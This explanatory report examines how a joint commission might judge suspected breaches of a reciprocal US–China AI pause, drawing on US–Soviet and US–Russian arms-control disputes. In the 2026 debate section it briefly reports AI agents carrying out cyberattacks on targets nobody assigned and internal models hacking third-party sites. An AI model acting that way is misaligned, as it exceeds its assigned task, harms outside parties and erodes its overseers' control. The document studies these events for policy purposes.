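# Joint commissions for judging suspected breaches of a reciprocal AI pause

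## What a reciprocal AI pause is and why breaches would be disputed

A reciprocal AI pause is an arrangement between rivals, most plausibly the United States and China, in which each side halts specified AI development on condition that the other does too. No such pause is in force. If one were, each government would at some point suspect the other of cheating, and it would need somewhere to raise that suspicion before ordering its own developers to restart. One option is a joint commission, a standing body made up of the parties or people they appoint, which hears questions about compliance with an agreement. Arms control agreements have created a number of these commissions since the 1970s, and their records provide most of the evidence about how one would work for AI.

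### What a pause would stop

Developers train an AI model by passing a huge quantity of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, which software corrects a little at a time to improve the model's performance. Frontier training, the training of the most capable current models, happens in clusters, which are halls of specialised chips wired together to work on a single job. The usual measure of a training run's size is its total FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer.

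A leading AI chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might use 40 percent of that capacity. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second and would take about 29 days to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. A tenth of the cluster would take about 290 days.

Running an existing model to answer people's requests is called inference, and it is separate from training. A pause need not restrict it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imagined dialogue, the supporter of a pause says that both countries would slow the training of new AIs while existing ones kept running. This makes a pause much easier to accept, but it also means that large clusters would keep operating in both countries during the pause, and the same chips can be used for training or inference.

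### Why neither side would stop alone

A state that pauses while its rival continues bears the full burden of pausing and may gain little safety, since a dangerous system can still come from abroad. Shlomit Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

A little algebra shows how much hangs on that confidence. Let p be the probability, in one government's eyes, that its rival is keeping to the pause. Let a be the value to that government of both sides holding back, b the value of racing while the rival holds back, c the value of both racing, and d the value of holding back while the rival races. Holding back is the better choice when

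p(a − b) > (1 − p)(c − d)

If the four outcomes have the invented values 10, 8, 4 and 0, the condition becomes p > 2/3. A government that is 90 percent sure its rival will comply stays in the pause. If an intelligence report then lowers its confidence to 60 percent, it expects to do better by leaving, even though the rival may not have changed its behavior.

This assumes that a is larger than b. A government that would rather race against a stationary rival than see both stop has no reason to hold back at any value of p, and better information will not change that, though penalties might. Craig Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each of the two states. If they are right, the obstacle is a lack of confidence between the two governments, and a forum that could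 build some would be worth having. The values of a and b also depend on each side's relative position when the pause begins. Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not agree to any deal that leaves China permanently in second place, and that Washington must therefore be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal.

### The argument over pausing in 2026

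In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement whose signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. They wrote that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone can understand or control the resulting systems, and that every company and country is under heavy competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the option of slowing down, but did not call for a pause. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, counted more than 1,300 signatories by September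 and noted that the letter did not define the pacing mechanisms.

Amodei has since argued for slowing AI development, but not for stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI's growing part in building its own successors, and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Under his three-step plan, companies would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, companies in democracies would coordinate on standards and on limits to the pace, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". He acknowledged that verification would make this last step difficult. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He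 argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great and that companies can build AI safely, adding that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues for the opposite order. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Development would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed set on racing regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. Lifland and Amodei disagree partly about how much time safety needs. Lifland thinks it needs many years, far longer than the American lead, so a domestic slowdown would not provide enough time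 without China's participation. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and Lifland reads him as thinking that a domestic slowdown would probably be enough.

The Trump administration has publicly raised a simpler objection, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stated on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, which reported the remark, thought it could mean either that Chinese cooperation might change the American position or that the position might stay the same whatever China did. Taken at face value, Bessent's objection is to pausing alone, so a pause that begins only when China stops too would meet it. Eight days later Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the United States was open to discussing shared AI risks with China. By November the two governments were preparing a dialogue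 with a direct alert channel for serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such a channel is far less than a pause, and even if Beijing promised to pause, it might secretly defect, a worry that the supporter in Astral Codex Ten's dialogue concedes is fair.

### Three ways to disagree about one cluster

A reciprocal pause needs rules for how it ends. A trigger is conduct by one side that entitles the other to end its own pause, and resumption is the return to the halted work. A company that pauses alone can decide for itself what to stop and when to restart. OpenAI and Anthropic did so in the summer of 2026, according to the Center for American Progress. After each disclosed that its internal models had hacked third-party sites, both paused training on new models, strengthened their safeguards and largely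 restarted. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) counts this freedom as an advantage of pausing alone, because a company can define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects. Two rival states would have to share one text, and each could interpret it to its own advantage.

In a hypothetical case, the pause bars any training run above 10^26 FLOP but permits inference. One state's satellites detect a new cluster of 100,000 chips on the other's territory. When the first state (the complaining side) raises the matter, the state under suspicion (the accused side) replies that the cluster belongs to a private company, which uses it only to serve customers.

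The two governments may disagree about the facts. Training a model and serving customers can each keep 100,000 chips busy, and in both cases satellites show a large building that draws a great deal of power. The company's answer that it is serving customers could also be mostly true. If it used 90 percent of the chips for customers and trained on the rest, it would still finish a forbidden run in about 290 days.

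The two sides may also agree on every fact but disagree about what the text means. Suppose the company's logs show that it ran an existing model on a vast number of problems, kept the best answers, and used them to train the same model further in twelve batches, each under the limit. The two sides could still dispute whether that was one run or twelve, and whether producing the answers counts as inference or as the first stage of training. Inspecting the chips more closely would not settle these questions. Clearer wording alone would not settle them either, because the drafters have to decide how much to forbid. Lifland estimates that delaying one large training run by six weeks, while research continues, delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. If that is roughly right, a pause worth having would have to restrict research itself, where the activity is smaller,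 more varied and much harder to define. One argument would begin with the line that China's state broadcaster, China Central Television, asked for in a post before the September talks, between a "genuine security threat" and mere technological competition. The Center for American Progress thought this was the right place for talks to start, but conceded that a party can always find ways to refuse a definition.

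Third, both governments may accept that a forbidden run took place but disagree about whose breach it was. The accused government might say that the company hid the run and that the police have now closed the site. Under general international law, a private company's conduct does not normally count as the state's own unless the state directed or controlled it. Negotiators can partly address this by obliging each government to prevent violations by anyone on its territory, but the dispute then becomes whether the government tried hard enough. The same Chinese post raised a similar concern when it demanded that Washington first prove its rules work against American companies. In the incident that alarmed Amodei, AI agents attacked targets outside their assigned task, so a government could one day also argue that neither it nor the company chose the disputed conduct.

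Each kind of dispute needs a different remedy. A site visit might settle what the chips were doing, but only negotiation or a ruling can settle what the text means. If a company has deceived its own government, it may be sensible to shut down the company's project and keep the pause in place.

### Four jobs for a forum

People who propose a commission to "resolve disputes" often treat four separate jobs as one. In consultation, the complaining side says what it has seen and the accused side explains. In fact-finding, someone other than the accuser gathers evidence, for instance by having inspectors visit the cluster and check its logs. Adjudication produces a finding, which is a formal ruling that a breach did or did not occur. Enforcement is whatever follows from a finding, such as an order to dismantle equipment or the reimposition of sanctions.

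Most arms control bodies called "commissions" were only for consultation. The US–Soviet Standing Consultative Commission, set up in the 1970s to discuss compliance with the two countries' nuclear arms treaties, consisted of a delegation from each side, with no neutral member and no power to rule against either. Where treaties provided for inspection, a separate agency with its own staff often did the work. Consultation is still useful because it can clear up honest misunderstandings with very little effort. But readers learn almost nothing from a proposal for "a joint commission" unless its author says which of the jobs the body would do.

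In a pause between two equally powerful governments, no third party is strong enough to punish either of them, so the main penalty for a breach is that the complaining side resumes training. Since that would end the pause, a government will want to be fairly sure there was a breach before it resumes, and the accused side knows this.

### A false alarm and a missed breach

The complaining side can make two mistakes. It can resume over a false alarm, when the cluster was in fact serving customers. The accused side then sees a real resumption, which is itself a trigger, and the pause collapses although both sides had kept to it. The complaining side can also wait, asking questions and requesting visits, while a real breach proceeds. By the end of the wait, the rival has a finished model that it can copy and hide, and no later ruling can undo what its engineers have learned.

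A government that suspects a breach can wrongly resume AI development over a false alarm, or keep pausing while its rival cheats. Unless the evidence improves, reducing the risk of one error raises the risk of the other. A government that requires near-certainty before it resumes will seldom act on a false alarm, but it will keep pausing through many real breaches. Resuming at the first worrying photograph leaves a cheat with little advantage, but a misread image can then end the pause even when the rival has complied. How much evidence to require depends on how quickly a breach would benefit the cheat, because that determines how long the other side can safely wait.

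Irving raised a related problem about companies in November 2026. He disputed the claim that it must be easier to persuade a company to pause on condition that others do than to persuade it to pause outright. A conditional pause requires the company to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors are doing and how they would respond, and he argued that companies tend not to act on such evidence. Governments are more used to doing so, because intelligence is almost always ambiguous, but they face the same difficulty. Lifland's plan, for example, depends on judging whether the Chinese leadership "seems determined to race". A state that promises to resume on such evidence accepts that it will sometimes act on a false alarm. If it will not resume without proof, its threat is weak, because a careful violator will delay that proof.

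## Private consultation between rivals: the US–Soviet Standing Consultative Commission

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defenses against long-range missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for those missiles. Neither agreement let either side send inspectors into the other's country. Each side monitored the other with its own intelligence tools, such as satellites and signals interception, known as national technical means. If a side saw something suspicious, it could take the matter to the Standing Consultative Commission.

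### Two delegations and no vote

Both governments had agreed early in the talks that they would need a consultative commission, and Article XIII of the ABM Treaty set out its work. The parties would use the commission to consider questions about compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". This wording let a government ask about a strange building without alleging a breach. The article also covered information that either side volunteered, accidental interference with the other's satellites, rules for destroying surplus weapons, and amendments.

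The two governments created the commission in December 1972 through the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Standing Consultative Commission*. Each appointed a commissioner, a deputy and whatever staff it wanted. The delegations were to meet at least twice a year, normally in Geneva, and either commissioner could call an extra session. Under regulations that the commissioners signed on 30 May 1973, they took turns chairing sessions, told each other in advance, when possible, what they meant to raise, and could write to each other between sessions.

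The commission did not vote and could not make a finding. It also could not impose sanctions (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017), but the two governments kept talking there even when their other diplomatic efforts broke down.

Sidney Graybeal, the American commissioner until 1976, and his successor, Robert Buchheim, described the commission's early work in a secret Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing, which the government soon declassified as *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). Buchheim said that complaints took up only a small fraction of the commission's time, and that the delegations spent far more on practical procedures, such as how to destroy a missile silo in a way the other side could verify. Under the rules they completed in June 1974, the owner had to remove the doors and launch tube, then leave the hole open for six months before filling it in.

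The CIA's *US/USSR Standing Consultative Commission* (1974) includes the minutes of the night they finished those rules. The Soviet deputy telephoned Graybeal at 10:30 p.m. to say that new wording had arrived from Moscow, and by 3:15 a.m. the commissioners had initialed the documents. They agreed to tell the press only that they had met for one hour on the first day and two on the next, leaving out the time of day to avoid speculation.

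The regulations required the commission to meet in private and allowed it to publish its proceedings only if both commissioners consented. Graybeal told the senators that the Americans had made clear during the drafting that this rule gave neither commissioner a veto over what the US government might release.

### From an intelligence report to an answer from Moscow

An American complaint began with intelligence analysts, who checked the intelligence against the terms of the agreements. If they found a possible problem, a working group from the relevant departments and agencies reviewed the evidence and sent recommendations through the National Security Council. The president decided whether to raise the matter, and the commissioner then spoke in Geneva from approved instructions.

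No written test determined which questions to raise. Buchheim told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that common sense ruled out questions that were trivial, would give away intelligence sources, or would take more intelligence effort than the answer was worth. The remaining questions had to concern the terms of an existing agreement, he said, because simply asking the Soviets what they were up to "would lead to madness". Graybeal said there was always pressure to confront the Soviets quickly and forcefully, but he wanted all the facts in hand before anyone complained, because a hasty complaint could hurt the side making it.

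The Soviet commissioner passed the complaint to Moscow and came back with an answer. He preferred to discuss the most sensitive subjects with Graybeal when only their deputies and executive secretaries were present, and he hinted that the questions went to the top of the Soviet government.

Raising a complaint could take a long time. The Soviets began testing a new missile, the SS-19, in April 1973, but the United States did not bring up its size until early 1975, because analysts needed time to measure it and officials disagreed about how to approach the subject. According to Graybeal, the commission heard no compliance complaints until a special session that the Americans requested in early 1975. The CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976) lists that session as opening on 28 January, twenty months after the commission first met.

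Buchheim estimated that the time spent on complaints was split about evenly between the two sides, because whenever Soviet conduct became too prominent a subject, the Soviet delegation would find something for the Americans to defend. In 1975, for example, it asked about 177 obsolete American launchers, some of them sold long before. Graybeal thought the Soviets had no real concern about the launchers, but the US government still compiled the status of all 177 and sent people to photograph some.

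### What changed in the 1970s cases

A State Department report of July 1979, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed with the testimony, sets out each complaint the two sides had made by then. In 1973 the United States found silos of an unfamiliar design under construction at several Soviet launch sites. Silos built for missiles would have breached the Interim Agreement, which banned new fixed launchers for long-range missiles after July 1972. The United States raised the matter in the commission, and the Soviets answered that the silos were hardened posts for controlling launches. American intelligence gathered more evidence during the talks and concluded that the answer was true. The United States closed the case in early 1977, without any change in the Soviets' conduct or the agreement's text.

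The radar of the SA-5, an antiaircraft missile system, was a more awkward case. The ABM Treaty barred both sides from testing air-defense equipment "in an ABM mode", which roughly meant against long-range missiles in flight. In 1973 and 1974 the Americans saw signs that an SA-5 radar was tracking missiles as they came down toward a test range. The Soviets denied any such test and pointed out that the treaty did not limit the use of these radars for range safety or for taking measurements. The Americans had themselves exempted both uses in an April 1972 statement interpreting the rule, and Graybeal conceded that the statement may have hurt the American case. The tracking stopped shortly after the Americans complained, although the Soviets had admitted nothing. *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2000) lists testing in an ABM mode among the gray areas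 that the two sides settled through agreed statements.

In October 1975, a new Soviet ABM radar appeared on the Kamchatka Peninsula. The treaty allowed such radars at existing test ranges, but Kamchatka was not on the list of ranges that the Americans had handed over in 1972. The Soviets replied that it had been a test range all along, and an older radar on the site supported their claim. The new radar stayed, and the commission instead recorded that Kamchatka was an existing test range and clarified how either side could establish new ones.

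Graybeal thought that only one of the Soviet complaints was legitimate. From 1973, American crews working on Minuteman missile silos covered them with prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet, with four to twelve in place at any time. The Soviets called this deliberate concealment, which the Interim Agreement forbade. The Americans said the shelters were there to keep the weather off. In 1977 the Americans cut the shelters' size by almost half, but this did not satisfy the Soviets, and in May 1979 the Americans stopped using them. The SALT II treaty, signed the next month, included an understanding that neither side would use silo shelters that impeded verification. Both American practice and the treaty text had changed, though the last steps came in the SALT II negotiations and the Americans never accepted that they had broken a rule.

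The Soviets also practiced concealment. It grew substantially in 1974, the United States complained, and by early 1975 analysts no longer saw it growing. The commission probably deserves little of the credit, since it heard its first complaints only that January. In 1977 the Soviets hung a large net over a test silo. They maintained that the agreement did not apply, but later took the net down.

Graybeal knew of only one clear violation. When the Soviets put new missile submarines to sea, they had four months to dismantle older land-based launchers, and by early 1976 they were late in dismantling 41. They acknowledged this before the Americans could raise it, promised to catch up by 1 June, and accepted a demand that no more of the new submarines begin sea trials until they had caught up. According to the State Department, they met both conditions. But the columnist Jack Anderson, citing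 CIA documents, wrote that the dismantling continued until October. Graybeal told the senators only that the Soviets "did eventually get back on schedule".

The commission could do least about the SS-19, because the agreement did not limit the size of new "light" missiles. The Americans had tried and failed to get such a limit in 1972. They then announced that they would treat any missile significantly larger than the existing light ones as "heavy", and therefore restricted. The Soviets said they disagreed, and later deployed the larger SS-19. When the Americans complained, they could cite only their own statement. The commission set the subject aside because the SALT II negotiators were already working on a definition, and that treaty eventually used weight to separate light missiles from heavy ones.

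### The Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983–1989

In July 1983 American intelligence detected a very large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. Under Article VI of the ABM Treaty, each side could build new early-warning radars only along the edge of its territory, facing outward. Such radars take years to build, and a network of them deep inside a country could help run a nationwide missile defense, so the rule kept either side from getting a head start on one. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood more than 450 miles from the nearest border and pointed northeast, across Soviet territory.

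*Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation* (Gertz, 1985) describes the exchange in Geneva, based on a leaked secret report. General Richard Ellis, by then the American commissioner, said that the radar violated the treaty and asked the Soviets to halt construction until the two sides resolved the dispute. His counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, refused. He called the charge groundless and said that the radar would track objects in space.

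This answer was shrewd because the treaty's limits on large radars exempted those used for space tracking, and the Americans had named space tracking among the uses of a radar of their own in Alaska, which the Soviets had questioned in 1975. Ellis replied that the new radar was in the wrong place to follow Soviet launches and landings, that it looked like other radars the Soviets had identified as early-warning radars, and that it filled an obvious gap in their warning network. According to the press report *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'*, Robert Gates, a senior CIA official, said that analysts disagreed about how much the radar would help a missile defense.

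The Reagan administration called the radar "almost certainly" a violation in 1984 and dropped the qualifier in February 1985. An interagency paper, the CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985), shows how little the commission was achieving by then. At the previous session, the Soviets had argued that nobody could determine a violation before the radar began to operate, and that suspending or dismantling the work was "out of the question". For the October session, the American agencies recommended that the delegation repeat the charge and the demand for dismantlement, avoid detailed technical discussion, and not renew an earlier offer of talks between experts. If the Soviets brought nothing new of significance, the commissioner could drop the subject until the next session.

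Soviet officials knew that the accusation was right. Vitaly Katayev (1986), a staff member of the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote in a note of 24 December that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced inward. Eleven months later, six senior officials, including Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, set out bargaining options in *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* (National Security Archive). The Soviet Union could stop work on the radar for more than a year if the United States did something similar with a new radar in Britain that Moscow considered illegal. As a last resort, it could dismantle the equipment if both countries promised to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years. The officials advised keeping the other American charges out of the coming summit because the two sides could discuss them in the commission.

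Moscow had also let American visitors tour the unfinished site in 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* suggested the tour might be a way to acknowledge a mistake without saying anything.

In July 1988, Powell told Reagan that his advisers were split over whether to declare the radar a "material breach", a violation serious enough to let the other party suspend or end a treaty (*Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*). The same month, the Soviets publicly offered their last resort, which was to dismantle the radar in return for nine or ten more years of the treaty (*Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*, Los Angeles Times).

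The treaty came up for its five-yearly review that August. The Soviet side sent Viktor Karpov, its former deputy commissioner, and he had lunch alone with William Burns, the head of the American delegation. According to messages in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Karpov admitted that the radar was in the wrong location. He suggested fitting baffles to narrow its beam and letting the Americans inspect the result. A few days later he floated the idea of the two countries jointly running it as a station for tracking objects in deep space. He also asked that, if Moscow gave way, Washington not "rub its nose in it". Burns rejected everything short of destruction. According to the instructions in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*, his government wanted the buildings demolished and their foundations blown up.

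The review ended without agreement. In its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), the United States said it had been urging the Soviets to dismantle the radar for more than five years, in the commission and through other channels. It acknowledged that construction had slowed but said that even a complete freeze would not be enough, and that it would conclude no new treaty on strategic or space weapons while the radar stood.

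The Soviets next handed the radar to their Academy of Sciences, but Washington rejected that too. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* thought the dispute had become a matter of "face", with one side determined to get an admission that the other was just as determined not to make. Shevardnadze made the admission in October 1989, six years and three months after the Americans first saw the station. He told the Soviet parliament that it was "an open violation" of the treaty, the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported.

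The commission let the United States make its accusation and hear the Soviet defense soon after the discovery. It could not halt construction or establish whether the space-tracking explanation was true, and the Soviets finally backed down outside the commission.

### Two verdicts, and the price of secrecy

Before Krasnoyarsk, the commission's defenders could cite a respectable record. Buchheim wrote to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that in every case either the Soviets had stopped the practice in question or new information had removed the concern. Graybeal credited much of this to privacy, which let the delegations clear up ambiguous situations without outsiders immediately announcing a violation. According to Buchheim, the Soviets tolerated nearly any language in private, including the word "cheating", but took it badly "out in the street". In 1979 the Senate Intelligence Committee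 also called the commission a valuable forum, though it expected the Soviets to exploit every ambiguity in SALT II and continue nearly all their concealment.

Richard Perle, an assistant defense secretary under Reagan, objected in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* that the commission was a technical forum for ambiguities, while "the problem is violations". The newspaper found considerable support within the administration for scrapping the commission.

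Buchheim's tally is weaker than it sounds because it counts any practice that stopped as a success, no matter when it stopped. The State Department acknowledged that the SA-5 radar could have been collecting data for a future missile defense. If so, the Soviets may have stopped because they had the data they needed. On the other hand, Perle faulted the commission for not doing something neither government had ever empowered it to do.

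His point is hardest to rebut in the case of the SS-X-25, a mobile missile that the United States judged to be a forbidden new type. The Soviets had tested it, and in 1985 they told the commission that they had deployed 18 launchers. According to the CIA document, the American agencies recommended that the United States use that autumn's session to declare the violation irreversible because "knowledge gained cannot be eradicated", reserve the right to respond, and then pursue the matter no further.

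The commission's secrecy caused trouble at home. *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird to President Nixon* had urged that the commission be staffed quickly. After leaving office, Laird wrote in *Reader's Digest* that the Soviets had repeatedly and flagrantly violated their agreements. Graybeal thought that Laird had stretched the facts, but the public had no way to check. Senator Edmund Muskie said at the 1979 hearing that when people hear a specific charge and get only a general assurance in reply, they tend to believe the charge. The Carter administration had tried to deal with this problem in February 1978 by publishing an account of the cases. The press report *Trying to Soothe SALT's Critics* described the release as an attempt to refute Laird and other opponents of the talks. The following month, the Soviets complained that the release broke the privacy rule.

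In Reagan's first term, the accusations became increasingly public. Everard argues in *Arms Control Discourse* that the administration heavily downplayed the commission's role and that press allegations of cheating further limited useful dialogue there. Publicity also makes it harder to back down. The Soviets could switch off the SA-5 radar without anyone outside the two governments having to know why, but they could hardly deal as quietly with a building that the president had denounced to Congress.

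### Was it the forum or the politics?

Bad relations only partly explain why the commission was less successful in the 1980s than during the détente of the 1970s. Its powers were the same in both decades, so they cannot account for the difference. But even in June 1985, when relations were bad and the two sides were deadlocked over Krasnoyarsk, they settled a technical question through the commission by signing a common understanding that limited one kind of simultaneous operation of air-defense and ABM equipment. By that September, the director of central intelligence reported no further instances of that kind, although two related kinds of activity continued, according to the CIA document.

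The difficulty of backing down distinguishes these cases better. A test range can easily change its schedule without anyone admitting a violation. The Krasnoyarsk station, which Shevardnadze compared in size to the Egyptian pyramids, was a violation because of where it stood and which way it faced, so no small adjustment could fix it. It also mattered whether the Soviet answers were true. The silos were control posts, as the Soviets said, so further observation helped both sides. The claim that Krasnoyarsk was for tracking objects in space was false, and those making it had no interest in helping anyone check.

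Politics seems to explain when the dispute ended. Demands in the commission had achieved nothing, and Soviet policy shifted under Mikhail Gorbachev, whose government wanted new agreements. Shevardnadze offered his admission as proof that Soviet foreign policy acknowledged and corrected mistakes. He also had a practical reason to make it, because the United States refused to sign another arms treaty while the radar stood.

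In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig examined Soviet documents and concluded that Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defense program, was not a decisive factor in advancing arms control negotiations, although some people credit this different kind of pressure. The program may even have prolonged this dispute, because Moscow wanted the ABM Treaty to restrain it, and the 1987 options paper treats the radar as something to trade for ten more years of the treaty.

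It is hard to know whether friendlier US–Soviet relations would have settled the Krasnoyarsk dispute sooner, because no violation in the 1970s, when the commission worked well, was nearly as expensive to undo.

### Which AI disputes would be silos and which would be radars

Under a reciprocal AI pause, the hypothetical cluster of 100,000 chips would resemble the silos if it really was serving customers, because the accused side would have a true answer and good reason to prove it. But proving it would be harder than in the 1970s. American intelligence could watch the silos until their purpose became clear, whereas watching a cluster from above would not show whether it was serving customers. The accused side would therefore have to volunteer evidence, as Article XIII allowed. The Americans did this on a small scale by producing before-and-after photographs when the Soviets asked whether an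 unfinished ABM site in Montana had been properly dismantled.

A company that trains one model in twelve batches, each below the limit, would present a case closer to that of the SA-5. Its government could stop the practice without admitting a breach, and the two sides could then agree in writing on how to add up the batches. They would need to settle such definitions jointly, because one government's definition of a single training run would not bind the other, just as the American definition of a heavy missile did not bind the Soviets. If a government instead discovered a forbidden run that a company had hidden from it, it might follow the precedent of the late dismantling of 1976 by reporting the problem before the other side complained and delaying something of its own, such as the opening of new clusters, until it had corrected the problem.

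In an AI pause, the equivalent of the Krasnoyarsk radar would be a secret training run that a government had ordered in a cluster it said was serving customers. As with the radar, the government would claim a permitted use of the same equipment, and stopping would mean giving up something its leaders badly wanted. A commission of two delegations could hear the charge and the denial, then hear both again six months later. The Americans had time to press their case against the radar because they found it in 1983 and did not expect it to work until 1988, but a secret run on 100,000 chips could finish in a month. By the next regular session, the case would be more like that of the SS-X-25, because the knowledge would already have been gained and there would be nothing left to halt.

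## Proving a breach without exposing how it was found

The United States could make its case against the Krasnoyarsk radar without revealing much about how it gathered intelligence, because the radar stood in the open and the Soviets already knew that American satellites photographed their territory. Secret AI training would rarely be so easy to prove in front of the accused. Suppose an engineer inside a Chinese laboratory passes American intelligence a page from the log of a forbidden training run. If the American delegation showed the page to a joint commission, it might well prove the breach, but Chinese security officers would learn that someone with access to the log had leaked it, and perhaps only six people had access.

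Intelligence agencies that withhold evidence of a breach are protecting what they call "sources and methods". A satellite photograph shows how sharp the camera is, and a quotation from a telephone call shows which line is tapped. The accused side then learns what to hide next time. Good Authority's *The Trump administration is revealing U.S. intelligence operations* describes how leaders must choose between compromising future collection to make a claim credible and protecting the source but risking disbelief. The longest recent dispute of this kind concerned a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729, and ended with the collapse of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty.

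### The missile and the testing exception

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them. Each side could inspect the other's missile sites until May 2001, when that right expired. After that, they could monitor each other only with their national technical means. Either party could call a meeting of the Special Verification Commission to resolve questions about compliance, but it held none between 2003 and 2016, according to Topychkanov, Kile and Davis in *US–Russian nuclear arms control and disarmament*.

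The treaty did not cover missiles for ships and aircraft. A country could test such a missile on land, at any range, if it used a fixed launcher built only for testing. According to the American account, Russia used this exception to hide a breach. It first fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometers, then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Each set of tests looked lawful on its own. But if both used the same missile, Russia had a mobile ground-launched weapon with a range the treaty banned.

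The tests began in 2008, and American analysts needed years to understand them. Rose Gottemoeller, then an under secretary of state, testified in 2015 that the government did not know until later in the series that the missile was ground-launched. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* reports that the Obama administration told Congress of its concerns in late 2011, raised them with Russia in May 2013 and briefed NATO in January 2014. Two senators asked whether the administration had kept quiet to protect another arms treaty, New START, while the Senate was debating it. The research service thought a few test launches probably would not have provided enough data for a confident judgment.

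### Six years of accusation and denial

The State Department publicly accused Russia in July 2014 without identifying the missile or citing any evidence. President Obama wrote to President Putin to propose talks. Russia denied the charge and complained that it contained no details. Brookings' *Calling Foul* said the United States was probably reticent because it feared exposing sources and methods.

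The United States released the details slowly. By 2017 the State Department said it had given Russia the designation of the launcher's chassis, the names of the companies involved and the coordinates of the tests. It published the missile's name that November. A year later Daniel Coats, the director of national intelligence, explained how the two series of tests fitted together in the briefing *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) suggested that this roundabout test program helped explain why the Obama administration had never published a "smoking gun".

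The charge depended on the missiles in both series being identical, and Russia apparently maintained that the missile fired from the fixed launcher was a different one. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, judge that the United States had convincing evidence that the missiles were identical. The United States showed that evidence to some NATO allies, but not to Russia or the public.

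Russian officials did not acknowledge that the 9M729 existed until the Americans published its name. They then said that it could not fly far enough to break the treaty. In November 2018 Sergey Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said that Russia had fired it to its maximum range in September 2017 and it had flown less than 480 kilometers. Coats said that Russia had never answered questions about the tests from the fixed launcher, and that it kept demanding information to learn how the Americans had caught it. The United States therefore withheld details partly because Russia wanted them, and Russia cited the missing details as a sign that there was no case. Reuters' *Russia Says U.S. Has Shown No Evidence It Is in Breach* (2018) reported that in December 2018 the Russian foreign ministry was still saying that Washington had provided no evidence.

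The Special Verification Commission contributed little. It met in November 2016, more than three years after the Americans first raised the matter, and each side presented its complaints about the other. When it met again in December 2017, the two sides agreed that the treaty was important, and Russia repeated its denials.

Russia complained about three American programs. The United States used target missiles with forbidden ranges in its missile defense tests, flew armed drones that Russia counted as cruise missiles, and installed the Mk-41 launcher, which ships use to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, at a missile defense site in Romania. The Americans dismissed these complaints as a diversion, but Russia had raised the targets and the drones as early as 2000 and 2001, long before anyone accused it over the 9M729.

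On 4 December 2018 the United States declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply. At a meeting in Geneva in January, Russian diplomats reportedly offered to display the 9M729 missile and demonstrate its range if the Americans would show that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The Americans refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile and its launchers. Russia went ahead with a display on 23 January and showed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés and reporters, but no American or NATO officials came. Russia said the 9M729 was slightly longer than a permitted missile only because it had a larger warhead and guidance system.

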